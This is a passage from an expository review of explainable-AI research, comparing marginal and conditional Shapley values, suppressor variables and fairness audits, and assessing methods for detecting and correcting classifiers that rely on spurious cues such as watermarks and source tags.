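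The marginal ranking was bound to do at least as well as the other ranking in this experiment, because a feature's marginal score on the log-odds scale, βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), is exactly how much the output falls when someone resets that feature to its mean. The experiment therefore shows how much the two rankings differ on real loans, but it is not independent evidence for marginal sampling.

A change that lowers an applicant's predicted risk also won't necessarily make them more likely to repay. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people often assume a change recommended by an explanation will affect the real outcome as well as the model's output. The loan experiment tested only the effect on the output.

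### Finding the genes behind a drug response

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a Lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, and both did better than a random order.

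The Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and set the other coefficients to zero. If it leaves out a gene that affects the outcome, marginal sampling gives that gene a score of zero. Conditional sampling gives it some credit through its correlation with the chosen gene, but also credits correlated genes that have no effect, so the benefit depends on how the genes correlate. These results come from a single simulation in which the genes' effects were additive. Still, a laboratory looking for candidates to test may prefer a few false leads to missing a gene.

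Changing the model from a Lasso to an elastic net had a similar effect. An elastic net penalises the squares of the coefficients as well as their absolute sizes, so it tends to spread weight among correlated genes. Its marginal ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso's, and Chen and colleagues judged it about as effective as the Lasso's conditional ranking. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. Changing the model suits a gene search, where the particular model doesn't matter, but it cannot explain a model that is already in use.

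### When conditional scores describe the data

Conditional scores are true to the data only if the model is. Let L be the label, and suppose the model is the best possible predictor, so that f(x) = E[L | X = x]. Averaging both sides over the unknown features gives

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] = E[L | X_S = x_S]

The value function then depends only on the data, and any other model that predicts equally well gets the same scores.

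This equality fails for a Clever Hans predictor. In the original tag-and-horse collection, f = h always matches the label, so its conditional scores also describe the data. The conditional scores for f = t instead give the larger share to the tag. These scores are wrong about the data, and also about the program, because they give some credit to the horse, which the program does not use.

### Features that remove noise

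Marginal scores describe the model correctly in both cases, but they don't show whether a feature has anything to do with the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the label z is either 1 or −1. One feature contains the label plus noise, x₁ = z + noise, and the other contains only the same noise, x₂ = noise. They could be recordings from two microphones, one near a speaker and one that picks up only the background. The model f = x₁ − x₂ removes the noise and returns z exactly. The second feature is a suppressor, which means it is independent of the label but the model needs it to remove the noise.

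Suppose the noise is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. A guess based only on the sign of x₁ is right two thirds of the time, and a guess based only on x₂ is right half the time. The model, which uses both features, is always right. The table shows the scores when z = 1. The output is 1 in every row, the average output is 0, and each pair lists the score of x₁ first.

| Noise | Input (x₁, x₂) | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
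|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−1, −2) | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 3, −2 | 1, 0 |

In the top row, the marginal score is 2 for the suppressor and −1 for the only informative feature. Conditional sampling also credits the suppressor. The expected output stays at 0 if only x₂ is known. It also stays at 0 if only x₁ = −1 is known, because z could be 1 with noise of −2, or z could be −1 with no noise. Only the two features together determine the output, so each gets half the credit.

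Haufe and colleagues suggest a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for the patient's age, which makes age a suppressor.

### Must an important feature relate to the label?

Haufe and colleagues require an attribution method to have the "statistical association property", meaning that any feature whose score is reliably different from zero must be statistically associated with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already argued that people tend to read importance this way. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version of the example and found that marginal and conditional Shapley values, partial dependence plots and permutation importance all lack the property. Ignoring features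 with low scores does not solve the problem, because a suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice the informative feature's. Wilming and colleagues trace the criticism to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others on interpreting linear models.

That paper proposed replacing the coefficients with the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the microphone example, this covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the suppressor gets no attribution.

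One can reply that the model does use the suppressor. In the top row of the table, changing only x₂ from −2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to −1. If the second microphone fails and records unrelated noise of the same kind, the output has the correct sign only 67% of the time. Whoever maintains the system needs to know about this dependence, which a score of zero would hide.

Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means in such a case. If the background noise itself changes, both recordings change and the output stays the same. This is true, but it concerns an intervention on the world, whereas the reply concerns an intervention on one of the program's inputs. As in the dispute over causal Shapley values, whether the feature counts as used depends on which intervention is meant.

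The warning about protected attributes is more convincing. A high score for age may mean that the model penalises older people, or that it corrects another measurement for age. Marginal scores for a linear model cannot distinguish these cases, because they depend only on the coefficients and the features' means. For example, the features in f = x₁ − x₂ get the same scores whether x₂ cancels noise or carries information of its own.

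However, requiring an association with the label does not prevent the error that backdoor paths cause. The tag is associated with the label, so a method can credit it for the output of f = h and still meet this requirement. The covariance method does this, since the output's covariance is 0.25 with the horse and 0.15 with the unused tag. A method that correctly leaves out the suppressor when someone is studying the data can therefore mislead someone checking the model.

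### Five meanings of zero importance

*Null importance* sorts out such disagreements by distinguishing five main things it can mean for a feature to be irrelevant. The table applies each meaning to the tag in the original collection and to the suppressor.

| A feature has zero importance if … | Tag, f = h | Tag, f = t | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: changing it never changes the model's output | Zero | Not zero | Not zero |
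| Marginal statistical: it is independent of the label | Not zero | Not zero | Zero |
| Conditional statistical: it adds no information about the label once the other features are known | Zero | Zero | Not zero |
| Risk-based: the best model without it is as accurate as the best model with it | Zero | Zero | Not zero |
| Causal: changing it in the world does not change the label | Zero | Zero | Zero |

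The columns for f = h and f = t differ only in the functional row, because the other four meanings depend on the features and the label, not on the model. A method that measures one of those four cannot show whether a trained model relies on the tag.

*Null importance* also advises against comparing methods unless they target the same kind of irrelevance. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, for example, tested how well the scores described the model's response to its inputs, while their gene experiment tested how well the scores found the causes of the label. Each result supports a method for its own task, but neither shows that one method is better overall.

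### Proxies for an excluded attribute

The distinction also matters in checks for discrimination. Leaving gender out of a model makes gender's functional importance zero, but proxies for it remain, as the arrest classifiers showed and as Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. So the model can still fail demographic parity, a common fairness criterion that requires the model's output to be statistically independent of gender.

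The marginal score of an excluded attribute is always zero, so it cannot reveal that the model uses a proxy for that attribute. A conditional score can, as it did for body mass index in the mortality model, but it can also understate the difference between groups. If the tag were a sensitive attribute, its conditional score for f = h would be 0.15, although the average output for tagged photos is 0.3 above the overall average. An auditor who has the attribute on file can get the full difference by comparing the groups' average outputs.

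Comparing averages can miss effects that cancel out. Ferrara describes models that favour a group through one feature and disadvantage it through another, so the groups' overall results look equal. The thesis proposes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from the Shapley values of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the explanations differ between groups.

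Such a difference need not be unfair. In a linear model, a marginal score is a rescaled feature value, so the inspector can succeed whenever the features that the model uses reveal the group. For the moving company in an earlier section, differences in lifting ability would be enough for the inspector to succeed. The inspector can point to a proxy, but someone still has to decide whether using it is legitimate. Ferrara also describes a test for rankings that addresses part of this problem by checking whether the ranking still depends on the attribute after accounting for the features relevant to the task.

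### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

The confidence intervals that *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* develops are for a feature's importance over a whole dataset. The method measures how well the known features predict the model's output, using

V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S))²]

and divides the total improvement among the features with Shapley's formula. The importances add up to the variance of the output.

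Estimating the squared error is tricky because v(S) is an average over random draws, and squaring adds the noise in that average to the error. The method therefore computes two averages from separate draws, subtracts each from f(x), and multiplies the two differences. The noise in the two averages is independent, so it cancels out in expectation.

In a simulation with 500 examples and five features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. This is encouraging, but with only 100 repetitions, each percentage is uncertain by about two points. The features were also independent, and marginal and conditional sampling agree in that case.

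A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but does not change what the score measures. For f = h in the original collection, the horse's importance is 0.205 and the tag's is 0.045, even though the model never uses the tag. Collecting more photos would narrow the interval around 0.045 and make the tag's importance more statistically significant.

### Eight kinds of score in front of analysts

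Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked whether the choice of definition matters to people who use the scores at work. Their eight kinds of Shapley value differ in how they fill in unknown features:

- Three use no information about correlations. They set unknown features to zero, set them to their means, or draw them evenly from a range of values.
- Three draw from the data, using marginal sampling, conditional sampling, or separate draws for each feature.
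- Two compare the case with examples chosen for the model's output on them.

In the study, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed a total of 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, including a private collection of real financial transactions, and the models were logistic regressions and collections of decision trees. The researchers trained networks to produce each kind of score quickly, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison.

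Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the Shapley values and short written reasons based on them. They decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as confusing or clear. Each participant reviewed cases under different conditions, including some without an explanation, and the analysis adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience.

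None of the eight kinds of score improved the accuracy of decisions, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Standard measures of an explanation's quality did not predict how clear participants found it or how useful it was for their decisions. These measures included how few features receive most of the credit and how quickly the model becomes uncertain when someone removes the top-ranked features.

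The study found no gain in accuracy, but it could have missed a small one, since 3,735 reviews spread evenly over eight kinds of score and a control would give about 415 for each. The task was also to judge individual cases, and a bar chart that does not help an analyst recognise fraud might still help a developer notice that a model relies on a source tag. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that better definitions automatically lead to better decisions.

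### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

A developer who retrains a model on the same data may get a different ranking of the features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that this is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher importance.
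- It is stable if it is the same for every trained model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

Their theorem assumes that one trained model gives feature j higher importance than feature k, and another gives k higher importance than j. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must then put j above k for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

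The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. It doesn't depend on correlation. The models f = t and f = h are enough to prove it, and nobody would expect a single ranking to describe both.

Caraker and colleagues argue that, when a model is retrained by an algorithm with no built-in preference, any two features in the same correlated group will each rank above the other half of the time. This holds only if the two features also have the same relationship with the label. In the paper's own simulations, the order never changed at a correlation of 0.7 once the features' effects differed by 0.2. The results for stronger correlations are hard to interpret because, at a correlation of 0.9 with the same difference in effects, one table gives a reversal rate of 48% and another gives 0%.

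Three independent researchers wrote the paper and checked its theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. AI agents wrote most of the Lean proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real models.

The paper's evidence from real data is more informative. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order of importance in more than 10% of the models. A dataset counts even if it has only one unstable pair and neither feature matters much. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. A breast cancer dataset gives a clearer example, in which two measurements of tumour cells with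 a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons across 50 models.

Caraker and colleagues also claim that conditional scores do not help when two features have equal effects. Their experiments do not test this properly because they use the "interventional" mode of the SHAP package, which computes marginal scores. Conditional scores still reverse between f = h and f = t, but the gap between the two features shrinks as their correlation grows. A chart of the scores as well as the ranking would show that the features are nearly tied.

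The paper's strongest claim is that checking a model for proxy discrimination with SHAP can be no better than tossing a coin. Two auditors who examine separately trained models may reach opposite conclusions, but both can be right, because the models may rely on different features. If they examine the same model with the same background sample, they should get the same marginal scores, apart from estimation error.

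To get a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful for studying the data, but it can hide a fault in a model that is in use and being audited. If half of the retrained models are f = t and half are f = h, the average marginal scores for a photo with both a tag and a horse are 0.25 for each, whichever of the two models the developer has deployed.

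## Finding Clever Hans predictors in trained models

People who audit image classifiers usually start with heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they found the source tag. A bright spot on a tag is evidence of reliance only if it would be fainter for a model that ignores the tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues checked this in *Feature salience* (2026), using networks trained on data they had designed.

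### A watermark on cats and dogs

The researchers took 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos have a translucent watermark, a logo with a line of text. In the balanced version, half the photos of each animal have it, so the watermark doesn't help predict the label. The third version has no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five ways of splitting the photos and five random starting points for each split.

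They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photo a higher "dog" score than a random cat photo. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Training photos | Confounded test photos | Balanced test photos | Test photos without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

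The networks in the top row did best while the correlation held and fell to 0.79 when it disappeared, so they relied on the watermark. They also used the animals, because sorting by the watermark alone would give 0.80 on the confounded test photos and 0.5 on the balanced ones.

The researchers then made two copies of each test photo, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods, two of them versions of LRP. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the photo, and Gradient SHAP uses similar sums to approximate Shapley values. Deconvolution is an older method that passes the output back through the network's layers. For each heatmap, the researchers divided the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole photo. A ratio of 1 means that the two averages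 were equal.

In the table, the first three columns of numbers give this ratio for watermarked photos, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two show how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training | Explained by presence of watermark | Explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
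| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |

On the copies without a watermark, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.2. The watermark therefore received roughly twice the average importance in every setting, and it received the most in networks trained without watermarked photos. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from photo to photo.

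The ratio was consistently a little higher after confounded training than after balanced training. To use that difference, an auditor would need a model trained on balanced data for comparison, and someone who had such a model would probably deploy it instead.

### Bright pixels and blank images

Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly respond to salience, meaning features that stand out in the photo itself, such as bright areas and sharp edges. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

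To separate the effects of brightness and edges, they reversed the colour code so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as the earlier ones. Adding the watermark now lowered the ratio in all three settings with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and in two with Integrated Gradients. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

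The reversal probably comes largely from what the methods compare the photo with. Gradient SHAP used an image of zeros, which is black under the usual encoding but white under the reversed one, and white is close to the color of the pale watermark. Pixels that match the reference get little credit, as with the all-black background in an earlier section. LRP-ε has a related problem, because a pixel with the value zero contributes nothing to the next layer and so receives no relevance.

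Marginal sampling from other photos avoids this problem because reversing the code changes the photo and the background in the same way. None of the five methods used such a background in the experiment, so the results are good evidence against these common heatmaps but do not test marginal Shapley values.

A second experiment used 15,000 photos of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half the animal photos and brightened half the vehicle photos. The AUROC of networks trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced photos. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter test photos, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave extra importance to the lightness of altered photos only when the network had learned from confounded data, which is what an auditor would want.

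### Does the watermark change the output?

Clark and colleagues judge the heatmaps by whether they reflect a feature's association with the label, as Haufe and colleagues proposed. By that standard, a heatmap for a network trained on balanced photos should give the watermark no special importance. But heatmaps can also be used to show which pixels affect the output, and a watermark can affect the output without being associated with either animal. It covers part of the photo, and a network may need its pixels to recover what lies underneath, which would make it a suppressor. The scores of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test photos, so the watermark did affect their outputs.

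The study compares the heatmaps with the training data, but finding out how badly they misdescribe the networks would require comparing them with how much adding the watermark changes each network's output. Still, the balanced networks scored 0.89 on all three test sets, which suggests that the watermark had little effect on how they sorted the photos. Their ratio was about 1.7 with every method except Deconvolution, which is hard to justify when networks that clearly relied on the watermark had a ratio of only 1.8 to 2.0.

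Ignoring the signs of the scores may also have hidden a difference between the networks. In a confounded network, the watermark should mostly push the output towards "dog". In a balanced network, positive and negative scores within the watermark might largely cancel out, but both count as importance when absolute values are used. Summing the signed scores over the whole watermark might have separated the networks better.

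The study also covers only five methods, with default settings, and one type of network. The researchers did not measure how much importance the methods assigned to the animals, and they acknowledge that it could have been as high as the watermark's.

Salience alone also does not explain the original source-tag case. The tag was equally visible in the images given to both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' models, but only the Fisher-vector model's heatmaps centred on it. The two models differed in many other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison. The new results do not affect the evidence from cutting out the tag and pasting it in.

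### Cues that the user does not know about

Checking a model for a suspected watermark is easier than searching it for any possible fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had already studied this difference in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the images of one class.

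To test whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had placed in another class. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class. To count as normal, a network had to move fewer than 10% of the images for every cue and class.

The test scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. The table shows the scores for dog photos with a tag.

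| Heatmap method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly for the network that ignored it as for the one that relied on it, and the plain gradient highlighted it more strongly for the network that ignored it. The gap was wider in the bone-age task, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.46 for the normal one. The methods had trouble with the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

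A user who doesn't know about a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the heatmaps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 with three of the methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation. The lower figures show that the heatmaps differed, but a user couldn't tell from a difference on untagged images that a tag was the cause, and two normal networks trained separately might differ as much.

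Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw a heatmap, the training images with the most influence on the output, scores from TCAV (which rates how much a named concept matters), or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

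| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty model. Heatmaps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one. But a median rating of 3 means the typical participant was undecided about a model that should not have been deployed.

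TCAV's success here seems to conflict with Goyal and colleagues' experiment, in which TCAV gave the highest possible score to a colour that the network did not use. The training data probably explain the difference. Their network learned from images in which colour and shape were correlated, whereas the normal dog-breed networks learned from photos without the planted cues. Real audits usually resemble Goyal and colleagues' case, because the suspected cue is already in the dataset.

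### When the cue is missing from the photo

A Clever Hans predictor often fails because its cue is absent, and most heatmaps cannot mark a cue that is not in the photo. For example, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the bottom right corner of training photos of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The test photos had no squares, and the network frequently classified sheep as cows.

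Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that matter most for a class. For one of these errors, it mainly highlighted the sheep. Someone seeing this heatmap might conclude that the network had used the right part of the photo and merely misclassified it.

Bacha and George therefore traced the error back to the training photos, in three steps:

1. For the test photo and each training photo, calculate how the network's error would change with each of its parameters. This list of numbers is a gradient.
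2. Compare the gradients. If they point in similar directions, training a little more on that training photo would also reduce the error on the test photo.
3. Find the pixels of the training photo that have the most effect on this similarity.

The training photo with the most influence showed a sheep with a red square, and its map highlighted the square. This map is also based on gradients, and a red square is highly salient, so the map might have highlighted it even if the network had not relied on it. The researchers partly address this by showing that the square's importance grew as they added it to more photos and the network relied on it more. Putting the square on cows as often as on sheep would be a stricter test.

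In a separate test with small photos, they kept only the 20% of a training photo's pixels that their method ranked highest and trained the network on those pixels for one step. The error on the test photo fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. The method can therefore find pixels that matter for learning, although a random choice is a weak baseline.

Marginal sampling can detect a missing cue without going back to the training step. For f = t and an untagged horse, the output is 0 and the average output is 0.5, so the tag's score is −0.5. For the sheep network, one could treat the corner as a single feature and replace it with the same corner from random training photos. Some of these would contain the red square, which would probably change the output from "cow" to "sheep". This works only if the background data include photos with the square.

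Other cues are present in the image but have no location of their own. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses images of rat ovaries, where the task is to tell growing follicles from those at an earlier stage. The two differ in their layers of cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger. Classifying by size alone is correct for 82% of the 1,507 images. A heatmap would probably highlight the follicle whether the network used its size or its cell layers.

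### Changing the cue itself

If an auditor suspects a particular cue and can edit it, the most direct test is to add or remove it and run the model again. Adebayo and colleagues' test of reliance only adds the cue. If every horse photo has a tag and no other photo does, this test would miss a model that returns 1 only when a photo has both a horse and a tag, because the test can add tags only to photos without horses.

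Many properties also vary by degree, such as the opacity of a watermark or the brightness of a room. Penzel and Denzler (2026) change one property gradually and track the model's output. Comparing only the two extremes can miss an effect. For example, if an archive stamps its photos with a half-transparent tag, a model might respond to that tag but not to a fully opaque one, so its output would be the same with no tag and with an opaque tag. The average size of the output's changes along the whole range would reveal the effect.

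### Properties and pixels

Editing a property is a different intervention from resampling pixels. In a causal graph of the image, properties such as the tag, the horse and the weather affect the pixels, and the pixels affect the output:

properties → pixels → output

Resampling a pixel cuts the arrows from the scene's properties to that pixel and gives it a value from another photo. Adding fog changes one of those properties and keeps the arrows, so almost every pixel changes at once in a way that fits the scene. Pixel resampling shows which inputs the program responds to, and editing a property shows how it responds to a different scene.

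A tag can strongly affect a model's output even when each of its pixels gets a small score. Suppose a tag covers 100 pixels, the model returns 1 if at least half of them match the tag and 0 otherwise, and half the photos are tagged. Changing a single pixel on a tagged photo has no effect, but erasing the tag changes the output from 1 to 0. If the other photos have no matching pixels in that place, each tag pixel has a marginal Shapley value of 0.005. These values add up to 0.5, the tag's score when it is treated as a single feature, but someone looking at individual pixels might think they hardly matter.

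A property edit is only as good as the tool that makes it. Image editors based on generative models learn from photos in which properties are correlated, so a request to change one property may change another as well. An editor asked to add a smile, for instance, may also open the mouth. The request then becomes a common cause of both changes:

tag ← request → horse → output

This is a backdoor path, and it brings back the confounding that the intervention was supposed to remove. Suppose an editor is asked to remove the tag from a photo of a horse but instead replaces the photo with a typical untagged one from the original collection. In that collection, 20% of untagged photos show a horse. For the sound model f = h, the average output would fall from 1 to 0.2, and the tag would seem to have an effect of 0.8 although its true effect is 0.

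To guard against this, one can check by eye or with a separate classifier whether the properties meant to stay the same did. If one keeps only the edited photos that still show a horse, the output of f = h stays at 1. Checking is harder for properties that nobody has thought of. The cut-and-paste edits in the source-tag study were safer because they left the rest of the photo untouched.

### Searching for the cue with generated images

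Unlike the tests so far, counterfactual images do not require someone to name the cue. Software searches for a small change to the photo that changes the classifier's answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives the example of a smile classifier. If the software changes the mouth, the classifier may be using the right feature, and Delzer and Bender call the image a true counterfactual. If the software leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark bolder, the classifier relies on the watermark, and they call the image a false counterfactual.

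An unrestricted search often finds a pattern of tiny changes that looks like noise to a person. Such a pattern changes the answer but does not show which property the classifier uses. The software therefore uses a generative model to keep the image realistic. The method that both papers prefer is called SCE, and it adds three further restrictions:

- It guides the search with a smoother copy of the classifier, so that the search is less likely to get stuck on meaningless changes.
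- It tries to change only one feature in each image.
- When it makes several counterfactuals for the same photo, it blocks the changes it has already used, so that it can find other features.

For a hair-colour classifier, SCE initially added or removed makeup instead of changing the hair. Such counterfactuals can reveal a cue that the user did not suspect, but a person still has to judge whether the changed feature belongs to the task. The search may also miss a cue, so a set of true counterfactuals does not prove that the classifier is sound.

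### Correcting the model

False counterfactuals can also serve as training examples. Bender and colleagues call their method counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). It works as follows:

1. For each training image, generate a counterfactual that changes the classifier's answer.
2. Show both images to a teacher, who decides whether the right answer has changed too.
3. If it has not, add the new image to the training data with the original label.
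4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

Altering the watermark on a smiling face leaves the smile unchanged, so the classifier gets an example in which the watermark predicts the wrong label. The new images add combinations of watermark and expression that the collection lacked, much as images of untagged horses would for f = t.

The researchers compared CFKD with five other methods:

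- DiffAug adds random variations of the images, made by a generative model.
- Group DRO gives more weight during training to the groups with the largest errors.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of examples from each group.
- P-ClArC estimates how the cue changes the network's internal activations and removes that change.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that change.

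A group here is a combination of class and cue, such as horses without tags. The comparison averages the accuracies of the four groups, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. By this measure, f = t scores 50%, because it is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two.

The five tasks, with their cues in parentheses, were to predict the brightness of a square (the brightness of the background), smiling (the opacity of a copyright tag), blond hair (sex), cancer in tissue images (the hospital), and the stage of the rat follicles (their size). For the first four, the researchers used 1,000 images and set the correlation to 0.96, where 1 means no exceptions.

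| Task | No correction | DiffAug | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

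Without correction, the classifiers for the square and smiling were almost pure Clever Hans predictors. CFKD did best on four tasks and came second to RR-ClArC on the cancer images. Bender and colleagues call its lead on those four tasks wide. That is true for the square and smiling, but on blond hair CFKD was only 1.6 points ahead of DFR, and the table includes no margins of error.

CFKD and the five other methods also had information that a developer may lack. The five others could use perfect labels for the cue, which CFKD did not receive. In most of the experiments, however, CFKD's teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty one, so the results are relevant in practice only if people can act as the teacher. A human teacher did improve the classifier on the square task, with a weaker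 correlation of 0.6, whereas a teacher that answered at random reduced it to guessing.

The method also depends heavily on the image generator. On the cancer images, replacing SCE with any of three other generators gave scores between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than leaving the classifier uncorrected. CFKD's gains were smaller for classifiers built on a foundation model for tissue images. It raised their average from 70.6% to 75.2% without retraining the foundation model.

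Unlike DFR, CFKD still works when the correlation is perfect. DFR needs examples from every group, and if every horse in the collection has a tag, there are no untagged horses to give more weight. CFKD can generate images of untagged horses, though someone has to confirm that they still show horses.

### Correction without knowing the cue

Most correction methods require labels showing which images contain the cue, and developers seldom have them. Delzer and Bender therefore tested these methods twice, once with correct labels and once with labels derived from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. They report that methods based on explanations generally did better than the others and that CFKD was the most consistent. SpRAy worked less well when the cue was complex or exceptions were very rare. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 paper that tested CFKD, so their results are not independent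 confirmation of that paper's findings.

Their study also points to a problem with choosing a method's settings. Developers normally pick the settings that do best on held-out validation data. If these data have the same spurious correlation as the training data, ordinary accuracy favours the Clever Hans predictor. Averaging accuracy over groups helps, but if the validation data contain only four untagged horses, one changed answer moves that group's accuracy by 25 percentage points. CFKD instead chooses settings by the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. This takes more of the teacher's time but doesn't require labels for the cue.

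### Inside the network

Correlation can also mislead someone who studies a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. P-ClArC, for example, requires an estimate of the direction in which the cue changes them. One estimate divides each activation's covariance with the cue by the cue's variance. Suppose one activation equals t and another equals h. In the original tag-and-horse collection, the estimated direction is (1, 0.6), because tagged photos usually show horses. Removing this direction replaces h with about 0.74h − 0.44t, plus a constant, so a network that used only the horse would start responding to the tag. Delzer and Bender advise estimating the direction from images of a single class. Among horse photos, h does not vary, so the estimate is the correct direction, (1, 0).

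Finding the right direction does not show whether the network uses the cue, because an activation can register the tag without affecting the output. Activation patching can test this by swapping activations between inputs. One runs the network on a horse photo with a tag and on the same photo without it, then repeats the first run with the activation that registers the tag replaced by its value from the second. If the network computes f = h, the output stays at 1, although the activation correlates with the output across the collection. If it computes f = t, the output falls to 0. The two photos should differ only in the tag, since swapping several activations between a tagged horse and an untagged street scene could also remove the horse. Swapping can also produce combinations of activations that no real photo would cause, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it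 handles ordinary photos.
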